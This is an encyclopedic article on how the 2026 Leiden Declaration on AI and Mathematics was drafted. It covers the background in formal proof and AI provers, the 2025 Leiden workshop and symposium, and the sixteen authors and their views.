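# How the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics was drafted and signed

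## Mathematics and AI when the Declaration was written

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026; "the Declaration") is a public statement about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematical research, published on 2 June 2026. It was written by sixteen researchers from 15 universities, by Universiteit Leiden's (2026) count, who began work after a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. They set out what they value in mathematical research, how they think AI threatens it, and what mathematicians, institutions, governments and companies should do. Much of the text takes for granted how mathematicians publish and check results, and it responds to two years of fast change in what AI could do.

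### How a mathematical result becomes accepted

A mathematician who believes that a statement is true has to prove it by deducing it step by step from definitions and earlier theorems. Even billions of examples are not enough. The mathematician writes the proof up as a paper and usually posts it on arXiv, a free online archive, as a preprint, which is a paper that no journal has yet reviewed. Almost every modern mathematics paper is free to read there, according to Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Specialists start reading the paper at this stage and often find the first mistakes.

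The author also sends the paper to a journal. An editor asks one or more referees, usually unpaid, whether the proof is correct, whether the result is new and whether it matters enough for that journal. For a long proof this can take a year or more. A referee's approval does not guarantee that the proof is correct, and mathematicians grow more confident in a theorem as other people use it, simplify it and teach it.

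Authors put their names on their results. They get the credit, which counts towards jobs and grants, and they answer for the errors. In return, they must cite the people whose ideas they used. This arrangement assumes that someone who can write a fluent, technical paper has probably understood what is in it. That used to be a fairly safe assumption, but AI has weakened it, and Sloman reports that journal editors now receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

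### Language models, proof assistants and formalization

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can then write text of its own, including proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Developers train the newer models to work through a problem at length before answering, and the record of that work is called a "chain of thought". A proof can be excellently written and still contain a false step that looks just like a true one, so a human expert still has to read it.

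A proof assistant removes much of that reading. Lean, the one that matters most here, is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows logically. Rewriting a mathematical argument in such a language is called formalization. It takes far more detail than a journal article, and Lean users draw on Mathlib, a large shared library of formalized mathematics.

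Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what the author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so Lean's convention is to return 0 when the result would otherwise be negative. The kernel therefore accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0, which is true of Lean's subtraction on natural numbers. An author who meant ordinary subtraction has proved something else, and only a person or another program that compares the formal statement with the intended meaning will notice. If the author declares the same numbers to be integers, the proof fails. The instructions for AI agents in *AIProver* (2026), a system that formalizes research papers, include a warning about this kind of mistake.

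Even careful people often make such mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them unsolved problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere maintain the collection, and they call a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one a "misformalization". By autumn 2026, contributors had fixed 291 of them. When the maintainers audited a fixed set of 100 statements after release, they found 14 that were unfaithful. Most of the 14 did little harm, but three were weaker than the original claim, so a proof of one could have been mistaken for a proof of the original. Reviewers who knew both Lean and the mathematics had missed all of these errors. Formalization does not remove the need for human checking, but it greatly reduces it, because a statement and its definitions may fill a page where the proof fills thousands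 of lines.

### From the 2024 Olympiad to the Leiden workshop

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including a problem that only five contestants solved. However, people first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

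AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the method an earlier program used to teach itself chess and Go. To train it, Google DeepMind had another model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, and it trained on every proof that Lean accepted before trying again. During the contest it kept practising on variations of the contest problems that it had generated itself. The method needs no human marker because Lean checks the proofs. It also works when some of the translations are wrong, because AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem.

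The announcement gave this outline, but the full methods appeared only on 12 November 2025, more than fifteen months later, in the journal *Nature*. Jim Portegies, the mathematician who convened the Declaration's authors, complained to Sloman that technology companies often keep key details private, and the AlphaProof delay is the article's example. A wait of that length is ordinary for a refereed mathematics paper, but it was unusual to announce the result without a preprint that gave the full methods.

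The workshop took place during that gap, so anyone who discussed AlphaProof there had little to go on beyond the company's outline. By then other systems had overtaken its score. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle and Seed-Prover, two AI provers that work with Lean, reached the equivalent of gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad. These were still competition problems, which have known solutions and which a gifted teenager can solve in an afternoon. No AI system had yet settled a prominent open problem on its own. Solutions to smaller ones soon followed. Before the end of 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to solve one of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement he started from contained an unintended extra assumption, but the proof did not use it.

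### The unit distance conjecture

The number of pairs of dots exactly one inch apart on a sheet of paper depends on how the dots are arranged. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which form eight such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. In 1946, Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of pairs grows as the number of dots, *n*, increases.

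Erdős found that a large grid has more pairs of points an inch apart if the inch is a longer distance that the grid contains in many directions, rather than the gap between neighbours. Five grid steps along a row, for instance, cover the same distance as three steps across and four up. By choosing the distance well, he got about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed with him for 80 years. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was of order *n*^(4/3).

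On 20 May 2026, thirteen days before the Declaration appeared, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. Because δ stays the same as *n* grows, the number of pairs eventually exceeds any bound of the kind Erdős proposed.

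The proof starts from his grid. If the point (*a*, *b*) stands for the complex number *a* + *bi*, the grid becomes a number system, the Gaussian integers, and the many equal distances come from the way primes factorize in it. The model replaced this system with a sequence of richer ones. Each has a degree, *f*, which grows along the sequence, and each number in it has *f* coordinates, every one of them a point in the plane. The argument then runs as follows:

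1. A fixed set of primes yields a stock of special numbers whose coordinates all lie at distance exactly 1 from the origin. The size of this stock grows exponentially with *f*.
2. Take a grid-like set of numbers from the system and keep those inside a bounded window. Adding a special number to one of them often gives another in the window, so a typical point has exponentially many partners, at least *e*^(γ*f*/2) on average for some fixed γ.
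3. The window holds *n* points, and *n* is at most *e*^(*Bf*) for some fixed *B*. The average number of partners is therefore at least *n*^(γ/2*B*), a fixed power of *n*.
4. Keep only the first coordinate of each point. No two points land in the same place, and partners end up exactly one unit apart in the plane.

The hard part is showing that suitable number systems exist for ever larger *f*, which the model did using theorems that number theorists had known for decades. Its proof gave no value for δ. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and seven other outside mathematicians, gives a simplified proof that yields a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, then raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The 1984 ceiling has not been lowered, so the true rate of growth is still unknown.

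Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Melanie Matchett Wood was more guarded. She believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had spent similar time looking for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble them because nearly everyone thought the conjecture was true. Both judgements can be right, since the result would have made a human mathematician's reputation and the model found it partly through an extensive search that people had thought a waste of time.

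OpenAI's paper includes the prompt, which was itself AI-written, and what the company describes as the model's final answer, word for word. According to the paper, people at the company examined the answer closely only after an AI grading system had rated it as very probably correct. Alongside the paper, OpenAI released an abridged chain of thought and figures on how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing. It did not release or name the model, and it withheld the full chain of thought. Alon and colleagues note that the nine mathematicians worked from a copy of the proof that had already been through a round of rewriting with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Anyone with the training can still check the proof, but outsiders have to take claims about how the model found it largely on trust.

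Wood raised two other points relevant to the Declaration. She noted that the model had tried a collection of Erdős problems, and that a single success does not show how often proofs announced by AI have been wrong. She also found closely related ideas in the literature that the AI's paper did not properly credit. The manuscript now on OpenAI's site credits the mathematicians Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire with the method behind the number systems, but according to the manuscript, people added the references afterwards. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, asked whether mathematicians who post their work freely on arXiv mean to make it free to AI companies as well.

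The result also gives a less trivial example of how a formal statement can differ from its intended meaning. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, put the theorem into Lean and took care to specify ordinary straight-line distance. Mathlib's simplest version of the plane, as pairs of real numbers, instead defines distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. The conjecture is easy to refute under that definition. If half of the *n* points are on the left side of a unit square and half are on the right, every left-right pair is at distance exactly 1, which makes *n*²/4 pairs. Lean's kernel would accept a short proof along these lines, but the proof would not answer Erdős's question. Full formal proofs of the real theorem followed within weeks. The one in *Beyond the Library* (2026) runs to 14,831 lines and assumes two older theorems, and its authors compared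 their Lean versions of those two with the original sources by hand.

### What kind of document a declaration is

The Declaration is not binding, and its authors cannot enforce it. It has an effect only when others adopt it, for example when a journal copies a clause into its instructions for authors or a funder adds one to its grant conditions. The Declaration invites this, and encourages professional organisations to endorse it and add their own provisions.

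Sloman reports that the Declaration was modelled on earlier documents about open science and data management. These are the Recommendation on Open Science, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, and the FAIR principles of 2016, which ask researchers to make their data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Declaration refers to both. It also places itself alongside two codes of ethics for scientists and the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which grew out of a 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers and asks institutions to stop judging researchers by the prestige of the journals they publish in.

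The FAIR principles began as a journal article with no authority over anyone, but the European Commission then built them into its research funding. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires grant holders to manage their data in line with the principles. The Declaration asks funders to weigh its values when they assess projects that join academics with industry. Those values may be harder to apply than the FAIR principles. A funder can check fairly easily whether a dataset is in a public archive with a proper label, but only an expert can tell whether an author has made a real effort to trace the ideas behind an AI-generated proof.

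## Where the idea came from: a conversation in Cambridge and a workshop in Leiden

Ursula Martin, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame had the idea for the Declaration. Ochigame and four colleagues organised the workshop that preceded it, where a larger group took up the idea. Jim Portegies, who attended the workshop as a participant, afterwards convened the authors and ran the writing.

### The conversation in Cambridge

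In the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Jim Portegies*, Portegies traced the idea of a "community document on AI" to a conversation in a Cambridge bar, where Martin, Harris and Ochigame realised that they would all be at the Leiden workshop. He told Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, much the same story in *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, adding that the three were in Cambridge for a conference. Portegies was not yet involved, so he presumably heard the story from others.

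Cursor also reports that the three decided to "organize a workshop" in Leiden. They probably planned only some sessions rather than the whole event, since Cursor calls the week in Leiden a conference and uses "workshop" for something that took place during it.

Neither interview names the Cambridge conference or gives its date. Two 2025 events at the Isaac Newton Institute, a centre for mathematical research, are plausible candidates. *Modern History of Mathematics* (2025), a notice from the British Society for the History of Mathematics (BSHM), lists a conference on that subject there from 28 April to 2 May. Martin (2025) gave a talk at the institute that week about why mathematicians had or had not adopted earlier computing tools. The other candidate is "Big Proof", a meeting on large-scale formalization, which began on 9 June with Martin's *Organiser's Welcome* (2025).

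The timing slightly favours June. When the organisers of the Leiden workshop invited applications on 23 May, neither Martin nor Harris was on their list of confirmed participants, so in early May the three may not have known that they would all be going. However, Martin and Harris may already have been invited but not yet listed. Harris and Ochigame are also missing from the list of Big Proof talks in Browning's online thread *Recordings* (2025), though they could have attended without speaking. The conference may also have been a different one.

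Leiden University's press release, *Leiden Declaration* (2026), does not mention the Cambridge conversation. It says the idea for a declaration "emerged during" the workshop. The Lorentz Center also wrote that the initiative began at its workshop. Harris posted a longer version of the press release on his blog, Silicon Reckoner (2026), with the same sentence about the idea, and both versions quote Ochigame. Two of the three people in the Cambridge story therefore had a part in publicising an account that omits the conversation.

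The accounts conflict if "the idea" means the first thought of writing something, but otherwise they fit together fairly well. Portegies also said that workshop participants discussed the document in several breakout sessions, and that many of them later helped develop it. A plan among three people could have become a group project that week. It may also have become a declaration only then, since Portegies described the Cambridge idea simply as a document. Crediting a gathering of sixty people, rather than a conversation in a bar, also obviously suits a press release about a community initiative.

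### The organisers and their aims

The workshop, "Mechanization and Mathematical Research", ran from 15 to 19 September 2025. Its organisers were Lenny Taelman of the University of Amsterdam, Johan Commelin of Utrecht University, Mateja Jamnik of the University of Cambridge, Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of technology at Leiden University.

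Venkatesh and Ochigame had been discussing the subject since 2022. That year the Fields Institute in Toronto held a symposium in honour of Venkatesh, who had won a Fields Medal in 2018. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022), Venkatesh asked for a conference on what new technology would mean for mathematics. Ochigame was invited to respond to an essay by Venkatesh, and planned to give one talk and go back to other projects. In the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Rodrigo Ochigame*, Ochigame recalled meeting people at the symposium who had spent their whole lives in mathematical research and sat around the coffee table asking, "What is it that we do?" Harris followed the same debate and published two essays on his blog before the symposium. So at least three of the people involved in the Leiden workshop had been thinking about these questions for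 three years.

The Lorentz Center, which hosts scientific workshops in Leiden, ran this one jointly with NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study in the Humanities and Social Sciences. The organisers wanted historians, philosophers, educators and policymakers to meet with mathematicians and computer scientists. Ochigame said that only a handful of places could have held such a mixed meeting and that the Lorentz Center was the organisers' first choice.

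The Lorentz Center's announcement, *Mechanization and Mathematical Research* (2025), describes an event meant to "spark debate" rather than a strictly technical conference. The organisers hoped mathematicians would "take a deliberate role" in shaping the future of their field. The announcement does not mention a declaration, but this hope is close to the Declaration's opening argument that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI.

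*Workshop*, the call for applications by Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2025), listed 23 confirmed participants and advertised another 25 to 30 places. It particularly encouraged junior mathematicians to apply and offered them some financial support. About sixty people from ten countries attended. Most of the confirmed participants were academics, but the list also included Thomas Hubert of Google DeepMind and Albert Jiang of the AI company Mistral. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Timothy Gowers, who attended but later did not sign the Declaration, noted "a surprising preponderance of algebraic geometers".

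### Talks and breakout sessions

Participants wrote questions on sticky notes, and each day the organisers sorted the notes into topics for breakout rooms. Wednesday's topics included mathematical intuition, teaching, and inclusion and safety on Zulip, a chat service that many Lean users rely on. None of the organisers had run an academic event like this before. Ochigame told the Lorentz Center that they had been apprehensive and were surprised by how well it worked.

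Breman's *Workshop “Mechanization and mathematical research”* (2025), a report in the Dutch mathematics magazine *Nieuw Archief voor Wiskunde*, is the fullest account of the talks, which covered many topics. Several themes in the report reappear in the Declaration, but the Declaration does not credit any particular talk, so the overlap is not evidence of influence.

Unreliable proofs came up on the second day. Kevin Buzzard, who leads work on formalization at Imperial College London, described a dystopian future in which machines on their own prove the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Journal editors in the room replied that a version of this had already arrived, because people were flooding them with supposed proofs of the hypothesis written with the help of language models. The first threat in the Declaration is much the same: plausible but unreliable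 arguments put pressure on the review system. Participants agreed less about errors in general. In a panel led by Martin, some saw the spread of mistakes through journals as a problem, while others thought mistakes could be fruitful.

Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University had opened the week with a talk on proof assistants. Her slides, *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, show that checking proofs was difficult long before language models. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's 1611 conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof relied on a computer to work through many cases. After four years, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the calculations. Proof assistants can deal with that kind of doubt. Breman reports that Riehl worried about what would happen to human understanding, "the real point of what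 we do", once AI could formalize mathematics automatically. The Declaration counts understanding among the values of mathematics, and suggests that organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in a proof found by automated tools.

Harris spoke on the fourth day about the companies behind the technology. He argued that Silicon Valley's business model depends on making money from human experience, and he cited the writer Kate Crawford on how much water and energy AI consumes. He then handed round homemade quince paste and asked whether there was any point in making it if you could buy it in a store. The Declaration also raises concerns about commercial influence and environmental damage, and asks mathematicians to consider whether a small or energy-efficient system would do. Harris was one of its authors, so a connection is more likely here than with most of the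 talks, but other participants shared these concerns. Ochigame learned a lot during the week about the commercial interests behind AI for mathematics.

Participants disagreed about what they wanted from the technology. Some were eager for computers to take over the tedious parts of writing proofs. Others, by Ochigame's account, thought those same parts were vital and creative. A panel chaired by Bryna Kra of Northwestern University discussed why people do mathematics, and the answer was "because we like it". On the last morning, Gowers set out nine possibilities for the next ten years and estimated how likely each was. He gave a low chance to an external disaster such as nuclear war, and a high chance to a gradual takeover in which machines might, for example, come to dominate combinatorics while algebraic geometers remained independent.

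### The last breakout session

The final breakout session, also on the Friday, produced a list of recommendations. According to Breman, participants wanted to:

- distinguish the interests of mathematicians from those of corporations
- emphasise open-source software
- set an agenda with politicians
- include the Global South
- update software licences

Most of this has a counterpart in the Declaration. The Declaration warns that technology companies could come to steer research, and it recommends open science, public computing infrastructure and regulation. It also objects to AI developers exploiting licences that were not written with AI in mind. This may be what the participants meant about software licences, but Breman does not explain the point. The main exception is the Global South, which the Declaration does not mention, though it does warn more generally about researchers lacking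 access to the technology.

These parallels are more significant than those with individual talks because the same part of the programme also led to the writing of the declaration. Breman reports that participants formed a committee to write a "Leiden Declaration", with Portegies, Ochigame and Harris as coordinators. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, also dates the start of drafting to the end of that week. Even so, many mathematicians might have made several of the recommendations without coming to Leiden.

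When the mathematician Terence Tao announced the Declaration online, he wrote that the workshop had made clear how important it was to spell out the mathematical community's goals and values, which advisers had long passed on to students informally. The Declaration lists five values before it turns to threats or recommendations.

### The public symposium

The workshop ended that afternoon with a symposium open to anyone who registered. The chair was Robbert Dijkgraaf, a physicist who had been the Dutch minister of education and the director of the Institute for Advanced Study. Leiden University's *Mathematics in the age of automated proofs* (2025) announced three speakers: Hubert, who led the AlphaProof project; the historian Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University; and Venkatesh.

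Hubert credited the success of AlphaProof and its predecessor AlphaZero to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and feedback. According to Breman, Hubert called large-scale reinforcement learning a proven recipe for superintelligence. AlphaProof's full methods were still unpublished, so the talk was a rare chance to hear about them from someone who had built the system. After watching the recording, Somo S. (2025) wrote in *Discussion*, a thread on a Lean forum, that they finally had an idea of what AlphaProof was doing.

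The Leiden Declaration describes the same approach to training much more warily. It says that automatic checking gives AI developers a practically unlimited supply of feedback, but that the case for using it often assumes that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general. Hubert's claim about superintelligence is a strong version of that assumption, though the Declaration does not mention him or his talk.

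Dick pointed out that the occupation of mathematician had changed over the centuries, and that people had disagreed about the place of computers in it from the start. She contrasted the Logic Theory Machine, a theorem-proving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed at the RAND Corporation in 1956 and that relied on abstraction, with the philosopher Hao Wang's view that computers should be part of messy reality. She expected the occupation to change again with the arrival of AI, but probably not to disappear. The Declaration's preamble begins similarly, with the observation that technology has repeatedly transformed mathematics.

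Venkatesh started from a letter in which a student asked whether AI was "destroying the soul of what we find interesting". He answered by distinguishing the usefulness of mathematics, including to other sciences, from its value in itself, as an exact language for thought and communication and as a form of play. This distinction bears on the student's question because a machine that solves problems for other sciences could replace much of the usefulness of a mathematician's work without replacing the experience of doing it. The Declaration shares his concern for students and predicts that AI will affect them disproportionately. It lists understanding and clarity among its values but does not mention play.

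Dijkgraaf had opened the afternoon with scenarios that ranged from utopia to dystopia, with business as usual in between. In the closing panel he asked the speakers for a positive message about the future of mathematics. Venkatesh replied that mathematics is an essential part of being human, and Hubert and Dick agreed. Dick added that she would love mathematics to return to older philosophical questions, and that AI might make this possible.

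## The sixteen authors and their convenor

Sixteen of the sixty or so people at the workshop wrote the Declaration. They listed their names alphabetically, as mathematicians usually do, and did not say who wrote which part.

| Author | Institution | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Jarod Alper | University of Washington | Algebraic geometry; AI for mathematics |
| Michael Barany | University of Edinburgh | History of mathematics and science |
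| Alain Chavarri Villarello | Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | Formalization of number theory |
| Sander Dahmen | Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | Number theory; proof assistants |
| Walter Dean | University of Warwick | Philosophy of mathematics; logic |
| Karthik Ganapathy | University of California, San Diego | Algebra |
| Michael Harris | Columbia University | Number theory |
| David Holmes | Leiden University | Algebraic geometry |
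| Mateja Jamnik | University of Cambridge | Artificial intelligence |
| Steven Kelk | Maastricht University | Algorithms, especially for evolutionary trees |
| Bryna Kra | Northwestern University | Dynamical systems |
| Ursula Martin | University of Oxford | Computer science |
| Bartosz Naskręcki | Adam Mickiewicz University; Warsaw University of Technology | Number theory |
| Rodrigo Ochigame | Leiden University | Anthropology and history of science and technology |
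| Jim Portegies | Eindhoven University of Technology | Applied analysis; artificial intelligence |
| Johannes Schmitt | ETH Zurich | Algebraic geometry |

### Errors in the press

Only about ten of the sixteen authors are mathematicians by profession, though journalists often called them all mathematicians. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026), a survey of the coverage, includes a Chinese headline about "16 mathematicians", and Cursor called Ochigame a mathematician. Ochigame works in an institute of cultural anthropology, according to Leiden University's *Rodrigo Ochigame*. Barany, in *Dr Michael Barany*, gives his post as senior lecturer in the history of science. Dean is in Warwick's philosophy department, and Jamnik, Kelk and Martin are computer scientists.

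The boundaries between these disciplines are loose, though. Dean has doctorates in both computer science and philosophy, according to the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy's *Walter Dean*. Kelk's publications at Maastricht University include work on measuring how different two evolutionary trees are, a mathematical problem that comes from biology. The authors have not always described themselves precisely either. The Declaration refers to their duties "as mathematicians". In *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*, a message to colleagues, Ganapathy described the group as mathematicians, computer scientists and historians, which leaves out the philosopher. The phrase "mathematicians and adjacent researchers", in the Leiden Declaration's *About this website*, covers everyone.

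The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* puts the working group at 17 members, but it had 16. The writer may have counted affiliations instead of people, since Naskręcki has two.

The figure of fifteen universities is correct only if both of Naskręcki's are counted. Two authors work at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and two at Leiden, so the sixteen have fourteen main employers, and Warsaw University of Technology makes fifteen. The catalogue entry for the archived copy of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists only fourteen because it omits Warsaw. It also places Schmitt at the University of Zurich instead of ETH Zurich.

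### The authors' earlier work on AI

On the day of publication, Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (2026) that the authors' relations to AI were "extremely varied". Their earlier publications support this. They seem to have differed more about whether to use AI than about whether to trust the companies that sell it.

Harris was among the most critical. In 2025 he posted slides in *Silicon Reckoner* from a talk called "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?" and an appreciation of the book *Empire of AI*, with a subtitle about "the nightmares that make generative AI possible". He also passed on a message from a union at Sorbonne University whose French title means "Work with an 'AI'? I would prefer not to!"

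In June of that year he published a guest post by Dean and Alberto Naibo on AI and "inherent mathematical difficulty". Dean's objection to the grander claims about AI was more theoretical than Harris's. According to Breman, Dean said at the workshop that technological advances do not help with intrinsically hard problems. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, offers one way to make this idea precise. *Walter Dean* lists a 2019 article by Dean on what that theory means for the philosophy of mathematics.

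A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but finding one can be much harder. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most *n* symbols is NP-complete, which means that every known method can, in the worst case, take a time that grows extremely fast with *n*. In such cases, a faster machine can search for only slightly longer proofs. However, the problems that mathematicians choose to work on may be much easier than the worst case. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture showed that a machine could settle at least one problem that people had failed to solve for decades.

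Alper was far keener to use the tools. A month before the workshop, his *Embracing AI and Formalization* (2025) encouraged other mathematicians to try them, although he admitted that he generally disliked computers and had found Lean frustrating to learn alone. In 2022 he had started running projects in which undergraduates learned Lean and formalized basic results together. He thought that AI would change mathematics whether or not mathematicians wanted it to, and that they should guide the change instead of leaving it to computer scientists, corporations, deans or funding agencies.

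But he was also wary of Google and OpenAI, and warned of the "corporatization of mathematics". He pointed out in a footnote that Google DeepMind had still not released the details of AlphaProof. The risks he listed include environmental harm, infringement of intellectual property, and surveillance by governments, armies and corporations. The Declaration mentions all of these too, so an enthusiast could agree with much of what Harris feared.

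Alper also founded the University of Washington's Math AI Lab with Vasily Ilin. One of the lab's 2026 papers describes how a single mathematician supervised several AI systems as they proved a conjecture about the equilibrium of a charged plasma and formalized the proof in Lean. The project took ten days and cost $200. Google's Gemini DeepThink produced the proof, Anthropic's Claude Code translated it into Lean, and Aristotle proved 111 of the intermediate steps. The mathematician wrote no code. The Declaration asks researchers to consider whether non-proprietary or small systems would do. This project relied on commercial ones, but it met the Declaration's call for disclosure unusually well because the lab published all 229 prompts.

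Another of the lab's papers, *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Alper co-wrote, tested embedding models. These models turn pieces of text into lists of numbers so that a search tool can find similar ones. The team collected pairs of statements that mean the same thing mathematically but use very different language. The models tended to group statements by their terminology rather than by the underlying mathematics. This matters for attribution because a search tool with this weakness could easily miss an earlier result from another field, which is the kind of source the Declaration expects authors to make an effort to find.

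Dahmen and Chavarri Villarello work on computer-checked mathematics, but their published projects are mainly about proof assistants, not language models. In February 2026, during the drafting, Dahmen won a large Dutch research grant to formalize modern work on Diophantine equations, polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Research on these equations mixes abstract theory with heavy calculation, which proof assistants handle badly. VU Amsterdam's *Vici grant awarded to Sander Dahmen* (2026) describes his team's plan to have an ordinary program do the calculation and the proof assistant check a "certificate" of the answer. For example, a program might search for the factors of 8,051, but once it returns 83 and 97, the proof assistant only has to multiply them. Chavarri Villarello and Dahmen had already published a paper with Anne Baanen on certifying calculations in number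 theory, which VU Amsterdam dates to 2025.

This work also falls within the Declaration's scope, since the preamble counts both symbolic and neural methods as AI. Because of this work, two members of the group could speak from experience about the value of formal proofs and the labour they take.

Ochigame had studied AI mainly as a social and political subject. Ochigame's 2019 essay "The invention of 'ethical AI'" is about how large technology companies manipulate academia. Ochigame told the Lorentz Center that language models reproduce the most common patterns in their training data, whereas anthropologists look for stories that nobody has yet put online. Given this history, Ochigame had reason to distrust voluntary principles as a substitute for law, and the Declaration does ask governments to regulate the AI industry.

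### What the convenor did

The initiators asked Portegies, who was not one of them, to guide the drafting after the workshop had ended. He told Cursor that he "tried to identify as much overlap as possible" between the viewpoints in the writing group. A convenor in this sense brings people together and keeps them working towards a text, but is not its sole author or its judge.

Ochigame and Harris began as coordinators alongside Portegies, but the June press release named only him as convenor. The Lorentz Center still called him "one of the facilitators", so the other two may have continued to share the work.

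His research gave him common ground with several sides. He began in the mathematics of data analysis and moved to AI, where he studies how people learn mathematics and designs algorithms that imitate the process. He also develops software that helps students write proofs. He told Cursor that AI's progress on mathematical problems was "incredibly interesting" scientifically, but that companies exaggerated when they treated it as a sign that artificial general intelligence was close.

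Schmitt and Naskręcki have the separate job of running the Declaration's website. The site lists them as its "current convenors and administrators", but Portegies convened the working group. They deal with technical faults, moderation, impersonation and requests about personal data, while Portegies handles questions about the Declaration itself, press enquiries and institutional endorsements.

The two administrators give their university addresses only as legal contacts, and the site states that this does not imply support from ETH Zurich or Adam Mickiewicz University. The phrase "16 researchers from 15 universities" does not imply institutional support either, because the universities employ the authors but did not write or adopt the Declaration.

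### The organisers who were not authors

Only two of the workshop's five organisers, Jamnik and Ochigame, became authors. The other three were Lenny Taelman, Johan Commelin and Akshay Venkatesh. The working group therefore did not include Venkatesh, whose essay had prompted much of the earlier debate, or Commelin, who had more experience of large formalization projects than almost anyone. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to formalize a difficult theorem in analytic geometry. Alper recounts that a team led by Commelin and Adam Topaz reached its first target within six months and finished the challenge within a year and a half.

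Their absence is not evidence that they disagreed with the text. Eight months of drafting is a large commitment, and some people who supported the Declaration left the writing to others. Kevin Buzzard and Jeremy Avigad, leading figures in formalization who had spoken at the workshop, were not authors either, but they praised the Declaration in its press release.

### Whom the authors could speak for

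The sixteen volunteered at a workshop whose participants were already interested in how AI would affect mathematics. Nobody elected them to represent the field. The Declaration is fairly careful about this, and bases its recommendations on "what we take to be" the characteristic values of mathematical research. The Next Web claimed much more in its headline, which attributed the Declaration to "the world's mathematicians".

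Six authors work in the Netherlands, four in Britain, four in the United States, one in Poland and one in Switzerland. None has a post in Asia, Africa, Latin America or Oceania, though where people work doesn't always match where they come from. Ganapathy, for example, took his first degree in Chennai. The omission matters for a text about access to technology, because a mathematician at a poorly funded university may worry less about becoming dependent on a company's model than about being unable to afford it. Also, no author was based in China, which was already producing some of the strongest AI provers.

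Eight of the ten mathematicians in the group work mainly in algebra, algebraic geometry or number theory. Gowers noticed a similar pattern in the workshop as a whole. In these fields, a proof is usually the main product of research. A statistician, or a mathematician who works with engineers, might have given proof less prominence among the Declaration's values. The Declaration acknowledges that it takes the perspective of mathematical research, but argues that much of its content applies more widely.

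The Declaration warns that AI disproportionately affects students and early-career mathematicians, but few of the authors were either. Ganapathy finished his doctorate in August 2024, according to UC San Diego's *Karthik Ganapathy*, and holds a postdoctoral fellowship. Chavarri Villarello has been a researcher on one of Dahmen's projects since 2022. Most of the others had established academic posts, including Portegies and Ochigame, who are assistant professors. Senior people can criticise powerful companies at less risk to their careers, so the authors' seniority may have made the text bolder. Most of them were also writing about younger colleagues' job prospects rather than their own.

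No author gave a company as an affiliation, although people from Google DeepMind and Mistral had attended the workshop. This protected the group from the charge that industry had shaped its recommendations, but it probably also meant the authors knew less about how AI companies decide what to publish. Jarod Alper's university homepage, however, now describes him as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, on leave from Washington. The page gives no starting date, so he may have gone there after the Declaration appeared. The Declaration accepts that mathematicians will work with industry and asks them to keep to the same standards when they do, so the visit does not contradict it. But the visit shows how hard it is to separate the mathematicians who issue such warnings from the companies they have in mind.

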